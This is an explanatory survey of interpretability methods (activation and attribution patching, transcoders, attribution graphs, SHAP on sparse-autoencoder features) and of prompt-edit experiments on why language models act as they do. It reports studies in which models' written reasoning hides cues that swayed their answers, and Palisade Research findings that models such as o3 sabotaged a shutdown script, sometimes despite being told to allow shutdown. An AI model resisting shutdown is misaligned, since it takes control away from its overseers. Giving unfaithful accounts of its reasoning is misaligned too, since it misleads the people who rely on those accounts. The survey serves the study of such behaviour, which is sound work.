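Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual recall experiment with 145 pairs of prompts, comparing random noise with a swap of one subject for another. When they restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time, recovery had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise and a much weaker one with swapped subjects. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. However, in some arithmetic tasks on another model, swapping produced the sharper result.

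The difference may arise because noise creates an off-distribution input. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small when it completed sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified many of the attention heads involved (a head is one of several attention units in a layer, each with its own attention weights). One head helps by noticing that "John" occurs twice. But when they added noise to the second "John" and then patched the head's clean output back in, the head appeared to make the answer worse. Its usual attention to the first "John" had largely disappeared under the noise. They call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of results from noise alone.

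Swapping also tests less than adding noise does, because it keeps information that the two prompts share, which noise can remove. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so a component that only recognises landmarks may have the same activation in both runs. Patching it would then change nothing, even if the model needs it to answer. The corrupted prompt therefore determines which contrast the result explains, as the baseline does in integrated gradients.

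The choice of output measure can also hide an effect. If the corrupted run already gives "Mary" a probability of 0.01, a component that works against "Mary" can lower it by at most 0.01, but the logit can still fall a long way. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend corrupting the prompt by swapping words and measuring the difference between logits. This seems a sensible default, but researchers who report a recovery score still need to give both prompts.

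### Attribution patching

Activation patching takes a separate run for every component, which is slow for a model with many thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

estimated effect = gradient of the output with respect to the activation × change in the activation

The gradient comes from the run that receives the patch. For patches from (2, 1) into (0, 0) in the small network, the results are:

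| What is patched | Gradient at (0, 0) | Change | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The estimate for the hidden unit is exact because the output is a linear function of its activation. The estimate for x1 is twice the true effect because the output levels off when x1 reaches 1. Averaging gradients along the path, as integrated gradients does, would correct this, but every component would need its own series of gradients, which would undo most of the reduction in computation.

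Real models have the same problem. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for the connections between a model's components. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the best-fitting line implied that the estimates were about twice the true effects. For the most extreme connection, the effect levelled off, like that of x1, as the researchers moved gradually towards the corrupted input. According to its title, the method still outperforms a slower search based on repeated patching. It can do so despite inaccurate estimates because finding the important components only requires ranking them well.

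Attribution patching can also miss important components entirely. *AtP* (2024) traces many such errors to attention, whose weights come from a softmax. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words and the first word's score is 5 higher, which gives that word a weight of 0.993. If a patch makes the second word's score 5 higher instead, the first word's weight falls by 0.99. The gradient at the starting point is only about 0.0066, so multiplying it by the change of −10 in the score difference gives an estimated fall of only 0.07. The paper's remedy is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This greatly reduced the number of important components missed.

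Researchers were still correcting the estimates in 2026. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a large part that depends on second derivatives, which take one further calculation, and a smaller remainder. This should help where the output curves smoothly, but not with x1, because the small network's second derivative at (0, 0) is 0 and the error comes from a sharp bend further along. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error. If researchers can identify such components in advance, patching just those would remove most of the error with little extra computation. Patching only the components with the highest estimates is not enough, since a saturated attention head may have an estimate close to 0.

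### Self-repair

Even an exact patch can give a misleading picture if other parts of the network compensate for the change. Researchers call this self-repair. A small example is

output = a + ReLU(0.9 − a)

where the second term is a backup unit that becomes active only when a is low. If a is 1, the backup is inactive and the output of 1 comes entirely from a. If an investigator sets a to 0, the backup supplies 0.9 and the output falls by only 0.1. Someone who took this as the importance of a would badly underestimate what it did in the original run.

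The gradient at a = 1 is 1, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 1. This is a poor estimate of the patch's effect but, in this case, a better account of where the original output came from. Holding the backup unit at its original value while changing a gives the same answer. That prevents self-repair but puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Which result is more useful depends on whether the investigator wants to know what produced the output or what would happen without a.

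### Transcoders and the replacement model

Patching can show that an MLP affected an answer without showing what it contributed. An MLP takes part in many computations, and one of its neurons may respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to try to break the computation into more readable parts. A transcoder is a separate network that receives an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. It has a very large number of units, called features, but is trained to activate only a few at once. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it, hoping that it responds to a single concept.

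Their cross-layer transcoder lets each feature read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

Σ ‖predicted MLP output − actual MLP output‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

The first sum runs over the layers. The second runs over the features and penalizes their activity. Here, a is a feature's activation and ‖W‖ is the combined length of its output weights for all layers. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and c sets how soon it levels off.

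The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each token. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the researchers replaced every MLP with transcoder features. The resulting replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would presumably be higher on easier text. Even so, the replacement model is too inaccurate to explain individual outputs by itself.

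To study one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. It keeps the attention weights and the scaling factors that normalise the vectors fixed at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. It also adds the difference between each MLP's actual output and the transcoder's prediction. The local model's output matches the original's exactly, but only because this difference restores everything the transcoder missed. Steerling-8B's logits add up exactly for a similar reason.

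### From features to a graph

Holding attention and normalisation fixed makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. An attribution graph represents these effects as arrows, or edges. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t, including those through attention. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives input from a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5, and from a "state" feature with an activation of 1 and a connection of 0.4. The edges have weights of 3 and 0.4. An error node, which represents what the transcoder missed, might add −0.2. The total input to "Texas" is then 3.2, and the feature becomes active if this is above its threshold.

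Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader cannot trace their influence back to the prompt. A full graph may have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it as follows:

1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Scale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply the weights along every path to the output, and add up the paths from each node to get its total influence.
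4. Keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then remove the weakest edges between them.

For example, suppose "Texas" supplies 0.75 of the input to the answer and the word "Dallas" supplies the other 0.25 directly. If "Dallas" also supplies 0.8 of the input to "Texas", its total influence is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. An error node that supplies the remaining 0.2 of the input to "Texas" has an influence of 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. These figures include influences against the answer, because the first step discards the signs.

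With the default settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand. Training the transcoder takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on a high-end H100 chip for an open model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. After that, most of the computation for a graph goes into backward passes through the model.

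### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

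The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to features that promote "Austin". Another led from "capital" to features that promote the name of a capital, and then to "Austin". The researchers found shortcut reasoning alongside these steps. They labelled and grouped the features before testing the graph in the original model.

| Change to the original model | Effect on features | Effect on the answer |
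|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" becomes weaker, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" becomes weaker, "Texas" hardly changes | "Austin" loses support |
| Suppress "say a capital" | "Austin" loses support | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | "California" becomes active | "Sacramento" |

For the last test, they took the "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and inserted them into the original run. This was activation patching applied to a group of features instead of a whole vector. It is the best evidence in the example because, although suppressing features could change an answer just by disrupting the model, disruption would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features they had inserted. The test shows that the intermediate step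 can determine the answer, but not how much the shortcut contributed on the original prompt.

Some of the other tests are weaker than they look. During these interventions, the researchers hold the altered MLP outputs at values computed in advance, so direct effects on features within those layers must agree with the graph. Effects several steps later could disagree, as could the final answer, which Lindsey and colleagues consider the most important check. The interventions also tend to be strong. Setting features to 0 often isn't enough to change an answer, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values. In the companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

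The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the idea that it kept the approximate size but got the last digit by adding 9 to itself. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92. The interventions support the separate paths well, since each mostly affected its own path, but the graph did not reliably predict the exact answer.

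### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. This estimate is useful because few papers on explanation report how often the method failed, but it reflects the researchers' own judgement and does not measure accuracy. They also say that their published examples are successes, and that even these account for only a small fraction of what the model did.

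Ameisen and colleagues give examples of several kinds of failure. One occurs because the method holds attention fixed, so a graph can show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier appearance of "Sally", but doesn't show that attention picked out that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

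How much attention matters varies with the computation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that patching a whole vector kept 0.90 of its effect when attention weights stayed fixed, so most of that effect did not depend on changing where the model attended. It also found that patches along a learned direction can work largely through attention, so the first result does not show that attention can be left out in general.

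Error nodes can also hide how the model reached a decision. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with erratic spelling and capitals, the model refused. The researchers could not trace how it had recognised the request, because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In one case, the model declined to answer a question unless features for a familiar name suppressed its "can't answer" features. If the model did answer, a default graph would not show that this suppression was the reason.

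The researchers also tested more generally how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature was 0.72. They note that other features might become active and dampen such effects, as in self-repair. A correlation of 0.72 is high enough to make the graphs a useful source of hypotheses, but many individual edges could still be wrong.

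They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A long chain of steps in a graph therefore needs more checking than a single edge, even though the graph's final output matches the model's exactly.

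### Transcoders with a different mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by a different calculation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Normally, a transcoder trained on this network learned the same two parts for each number. Olah then repeated one input many times in the training data. This input had 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. With this data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised the input as a whole, although the network treats each position separately.

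This happens because of the sparsity penalty, since computing the answer properly takes three active features, whereas recognising the repeated input takes one. That one feature might add ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) to each of the first three outputs, which gives the correct result of (1, 1, 1) for the input (1, 1, 1). If x1 rises to 1.1, the true output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), but this feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). An attribution graph would then wrongly show that each output depended on all three inputs.

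Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match the MLP's derivatives, which reveal this difference. That removed the memorising feature in the toy model but left some others slightly distorted. The result shows that accurate outputs and readable features do not establish that an explanation is faithful. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and it does not show how often transcoders for language models have this problem.

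In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identified a problem specific to features that write to several layers. In a toy model of logical operations whose steps were known, the cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. For instance, if the model computes B from A and then C from B, a feature that detects A can write both B and C directly. The output is correct at every layer, but the explanation omits the step from B to C.

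Training can favour this because the objective doesn't reward the transcoder for keeping the intermediate step, and the penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues can be lower without it. Suppose the faithful version has two features, each with an activation of 1 and output weights of length 1. If the penalty is still in its nearly linear range, it totals 2 for the pair. One feature that writes to both layers has output weights with a combined length of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41. If the penalty has levelled off, it is about 1 for the single feature and 2 for the pair.

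The paper also reports preliminary evidence from language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different explanations of the same behaviour. Nobody knows the true computation in those cases, so it is unclear which explanation was wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible example. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly reinforcing one another, while the cross-layer graph showed no such process.

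In the Dallas example, the swap to California is good evidence for the "Texas" step because it changed the original model's answer. But a cross-layer transcoder might produce the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" by skipping a step. Changing the "Texas" features tests only the longer path, so the shortcut needs a separate test.

### Applying SHAP to internal features

Applying an ordinary attribution method to internal features might avoid the need to build a graph. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences from film reviews. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder that had 32,768 of them. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder but reconstructs the activations at one point in the network instead of predicting an MLP's output.

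Researchers trained probes to predict whether a sentence was positive or negative, using features inside GPT-2. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction. To measure causal effects, they altered the features in GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

For a probe with one hidden layer, the three methods agreed moderately to strongly with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the effects on GPT-2. Over 116 features, SHAP's correlation was 0.28 with the size of the effect and −0.16 with its direction, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. Agreement between the methods was therefore poor evidence that they had found the features that affected GPT-2.

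The researchers also compared SHAP scores for individual sentences with scores averaged over many sentences. A feature with a high average score can be inactive in a particular sentence, where removing it has no effect, so they also made the comparison using only active features.

| Correlation with the measured effect, active features only | Scores for the individual sentence | Averaged scores |
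|---|---|---|
| Size, linear probe | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Direction, linear probe | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Size, probe with a hidden layer | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction, probe with a hidden layer | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Scores for individual sentences predicted direction better than averaged scores did, but the correlations were still weak. Averaged scores predicted size at least as well. An explanation of one sentence may contain information that averaging loses and still not reliably predict what the model will do.

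In another test, the researchers added a sentiment-bearing clause to neutral sentences or deleted the only sentiment word from other sentences. They then checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activations had changed. For a randomly chosen pair of one changed and one unchanged feature, SHAP scored the changed one higher 79% of the time after additions but only 52% after deletions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion may change many features, each too slightly to detect.

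The SHAP attributions explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2. SHAP could be perfectly faithful to the probe and still fail this test, because a probe can rely on information that GPT-2 doesn't use for its own predictions. The logit difference was also an imperfect measure of sentiment, since it moved in the expected direction for only 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions. The experiment is good evidence against treating explanations of a probe as explanations of the language model, but weaker evidence against SHAP itself. A fairer test would apply SHAP to GPT-2's own logit difference, so that the attributions and the interventions concerned the same output.

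## Testing why a language model acted as it did (2023–2026)

A language model can produce a single word, an essay or a long series of actions, and people often want to know the reason for a pattern throughout the output. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can also generate an explanation of its own behavior in fluent English.

### Asking the model

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that models' explanations of their own answers need checking because they can be plausible without being faithful. The researchers added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not attribute the answers to the cues.

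Language models still often fail to mention cues that influenced their answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, planted cues in prompts to two versions of the language model Qwen, then asked each model why it had given its answer. They looked at cases in which removing the cue usually changed the answer. When the cue was the user's opinion about a moral dilemma, the 8-billion-parameter version named it 1% of the time and the 397-billion-parameter version never did. When the cue was a hint in an exam question, the smaller version named it 9% of the time and the larger one 38%.

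The same problem occurs when nobody has planted anything. The researchers found a prompt that asked for a short story about two television shows from a list of 14. The smaller Qwen model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity may have contributed too, but the reasoning gave no sign that the order of the list mattered.

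A model's stated reason is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which someone can test by changing the prompt.

### Editing the prompt and comparing rates

Moving the show down the list was a counterfactual experiment. The general procedure is:

1. Turn the behaviour into a yes/no question about a single response, run the prompt many times, and record how often the answer is yes.
2. Propose a cause in the prompt.
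3. Edit that element and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the edited prompt equally often and ask the same question about each response.
5. Compare the two rates.

This resembles the search for counterfactual explanations of a classifier, except that a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, because it usually draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 60% of responses and an edit has no effect on it. An investigator who runs the original and edited prompts once each still has a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) of seeing the behaviour before the edit and not after it. With 30 runs of each prompt, the behaviour's frequency will differ by more than 25 percentage points about one time in 20 by chance alone. With 10 runs of each, the corresponding difference is 43 points.

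When the output is a series of actions, the result can depend on which yes/no question researchers ask about it. For example, an agent that saves its work before obeying an order to stop counts as either complying or resisting, depending on the definition.

Changing only one thing in a prompt is also hard. Replacing "my 15-year-old son" with "my colleague" to test whether a model responds to age changes the family relationship and the tone as well. Some outputs are so unstable that almost any edit affects them. Karvonen and colleagues mention stories in which the main character's name changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial rewording. One safeguard is to word the same change in several ways, and another is to edit something that should be irrelevant and check that the rate of the behavior stays the same.

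### Automating the investigation

Most earlier experiments of this kind used planted cues, so the researchers knew the cause in advance. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and then investigates it. For their main evaluation, they ran each model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real chatbot users. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, read the responses and flagged surprising behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time. It then proposed causes and ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. A separate model answered the same yes/no question about every response. A judge model scored how well the experiments supported each explanation, and only explanations that scored at least 8 out of 10 stayed in the dataset. Each investigation cost about $1.90.

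One case concerned a mistake Google's Gemma-3-27B made when a user asked it to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first argument and then adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly but then stated that the result was between 2 and 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

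| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the arguments "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max", as "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", as "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each argument does | 73% |
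| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

The investigator concluded that the two names together suggest a range from "min" to "max", and that this overrides Gemma's own arithmetic. The result for "upper" and "lower" is especially good evidence because those words were not in the original prompt, yet the mistake came back with them, as expected if the meaning of the names causes it.

Other parts of the investigator's report are less well supported. The investigator rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug, because Gemma still made the mistake when the user asked about bugs. But asking about bugs halved the error rate, so the wording of the question also seems to matter. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

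### Scoring explanations by what they predict

A correct explanation should help someone predict what an edit will do. Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are not easy to spot, because the investigator had thought each edit promising enough to try. They also removed claims with vague causes, claims whose effect did not recur in a new test, and claims about edits that had changed several things. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained.

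They then used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the features active in it. A predictor model, with or without one of these tools, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

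| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The team also tried other settings and prompts, but none helped. The result is more credible because each of the four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools.

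The tools often identified both the edited element and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder stated that the element caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the claims where it did. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

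Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations. They excluded methods that intervene, such as activation patching, because an intervention would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to guess. The test also covers only behaviours whose causes someone can edit in a prompt, and in those cases running the edit is simpler than using the tools. People need the tools most where no clean edit exists, for example to find out whether a model internally treated a prompt as a possible test without mentioning it in its output. The tools' failure at the easier task suggests they may also fail at the harder one, but the two tasks may depend on different information.

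### Training models on the results

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. Each model was given a conversation it had taken part in, followed by a claim about an edit, and learned to answer yes or no. The smaller model trained on about 37,000 claims and the larger one on about 40,000. On new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which was given the same conversations.

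The training also helped with planted cues, which it had not included. The question was whether the model's answer would change if the cue were removed, and half of the correct answers were yes. These accuracies follow from the published error rates:

| Model | User's opinion, before and after training | Exam hint, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 50%, 87% | 50%, 65% |
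| Qwen, 397 billion parameters | 50%, 56% | 59%, 72% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always answered yes and the larger one almost always answered no. Even after training, the larger model recognised the influence of the user's opinion in only 11% of the cases where that influence was present.

To test whether the models had learned to use private knowledge of their own workings, the researchers trained the smaller Qwen model and a similar-sized Llama model on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The test therefore found no sign that the models used such knowledge, and their success may come entirely from training on thousands of examples.

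Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. After training, the smaller model's explanations of its verdicts on moral dilemmas cited one cue, the user's opinion, in 84% of the cases where that opinion had affected the verdict, but also in 82% of those where it had not. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to cues rose from 59% to 68%. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

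### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The best-known argument about what prompt edits can show is about models' motives. Palisade Research, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, gave language models a series of maths problems to solve on a simulated computer. After the third, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. In 2025, *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 still resisted in 7 of 100 runs and codex-mini, a related OpenAI model, in 12, according to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*.

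A team at Google DeepMind suspected that models sabotaged their own shutdown because they had received two conflicting instructions without a clear indication of which took priority, rather than from a desire to survive, as it might appear. The team rebuilt the shutdown experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
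| The prompt warns of a possible shutdown and tells the model to comply | 84% |
| The prompt adds that this takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

In calculating Gemini's 7% compliance rate, the team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily sabotage. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. With the clarified prompts, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

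The version with the late shutdown is the best evidence for this reading. It removes the conflict between the orders but keeps the original instructions, and a strong drive to survive should have caused resistance there too. The clarified prompt is weaker evidence about motive, because a firm order can override a motive without revealing what it was. The new prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, apparently treating this as the way to accept the shutdown.

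The threat to wipe the model tests for a survival drive more directly, but the team added it to a prompt that already produced 100% compliance, so a weak drive could easily have gone unnoticed. Adding it to the prompt with 84% compliance would have been better, because a drop to 60%, for example, would have been visible.

The team had also read Gemini's written reasoning. In a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and in 89% of those with one, it included speculation that the shutdown was part of the puzzle. Like any other stated reason, such remarks are weak evidence of why a model acted as it did, but they gave the team a hypothesis to test with the edits.

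In Palisade's reply, one of its researchers wrote that the group had never claimed a survival motive, and that both sides attributed the behaviour largely to a drive to finish the task. He disagreed about how much the clarified prompt had shown. Palisade had tried the same sentence about precedence, and some models still resisted. He added that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a given behaviour, so finding one does not explain the behaviour. This also applies to prompts that produce a behaviour, but he said Palisade had found the resistance on about its second attempt.

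In the group's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, up to 97% of the time in the worst case among many models and prompts. Resistance also depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. To the researchers' surprise, models obeyed less often when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers usually put their standing instructions. In a test with a robot in February 2026, Palisade Research again found that explicit instructions reduced resistance in simulated trials without eliminating it.

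These results are more consistent than they appear from the headlines. Whether a model resists depends on the unfinished task and on how the prompt prioritizes its instructions, and the effect of any particular wording varies between models. If a model never resists in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the result applies only to the prompt and model tested.

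The edits don't establish why the models give the task such high priority. A commenter on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* suggested that the models behave as if they were still in training, with a hidden grader rewarding completed tasks. If so, a prompt that sets out different grading rules should stop the resistance. But an instruction about precedence might also work by changing what the models expect to be rewarded, so its success cannot distinguish this explanation from simple confusion.

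People also disagree about whether the motive matters. Some argue that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its work is already following the worrying logic, since being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the prompt can limit a goal that comes from the prompt, but could not limit one that the model carries between situations. This distinction seems more useful for an experimenter because it gives a prediction to test. If the resistance comes from the prompt, it should disappear when there is no task left, as it did in the version with the late shutdown. A goal instilled by training would be a harder case, because none of these edits can remove it.

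### Which edits models acknowledge

Prompt edits can also show which influences a model leaves out of its stated reasons. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models to decide whether to launch systems such as a hospital triage assistant. Before deciding, the models could inspect evidence about the system's safety, but doing so sometimes lost them points. In cases where a model had skipped the inspection, Tafveez edited one element of the prompt and recorded whether the model now inspected the evidence and whether its new rationale mentioned the edited element.

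| Edit | Decisions that changed | Rationales that mentioned the element |
|---|---|---|
| Make the inspection free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Make the possible problem more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| Offer a named report instead of background records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| Raise the probability of a problem to 70% | 9–66% | 92–97% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

The third row resembles the 2023 results with planted cues. Describing the evidence as a report changed at least about half of the decisions, yet many rationales didn't mention it. In the last row, Sonnet nearly always mentioned the probability, although raising it changed only 30% of its decisions. Tafveez sees this as the opposite failure, but it is less clearly a failure, because a model can consider a probability, find that the cost of the inspection outweighs it, and report this accurately.

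Tafveez chose these cases because an edit might matter, and most combinations of model and edit had only 23 to 45 cases, so the percentages don't show how often each influence operates in general. Some of the models might also have inspected the evidence if they had been run again on the same prompt, and the table counts those changes too. Some edits changed more than one thing. The most severe problem was bias against a protected group, which adds legal risk as well as greater harm, and replacing the records with a report also required rewording the statements about probability and severity.

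### Following an edit through the network

Editing a prompt can show that a sentence influenced a model's response without showing how. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied both whether and how one sentence influenced responses. They asked models whether the writer of a post about a personal conflict was in the wrong, with and without the user remark "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The remark lowered the accuracy of a small Gemma model from 76.2% to 72.6% and that of a small DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%. A keyword search followed by a manual check found that at least 4 of 500 Gemma responses and at least 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses acknowledged the remark.

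Two sampled responses may differ in every sentence, which makes their activations hard to compare. Im and colleagues therefore ran one finished response through the model twice, once after each prompt, and compared the probabilities the model gave to possible next words at every position. This removes the randomness of sampling, but it shows only how the remark changes those probabilities within a given text, not what different text the model might have written.

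They measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the KL divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(word) · log [p(word) / q(word)]

Here p is the target, which is the set of probabilities after one prompt, and q is the set after the other. An intervention's recovery is the share of this divergence that it removes. Suppose the model chooses between two words, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the target and 0.5 and 0.5 in the other run. The divergence is 0.193. If an intervention moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to 0.092, so the recovery is 53%.

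To trace the remark's influence through the model, they trained a small network that adjusts the activations in a middle layer so that the model behaves as if it had seen the other prompt. They then used integrated gradients to estimate which adjustments mattered most. Many were at the words of the question and at line breaks, spaces and punctuation in the response, rather than at the words that express the argument. Removing adjustments one at a time gave a broadly similar ranking, with median rank correlations of 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek.

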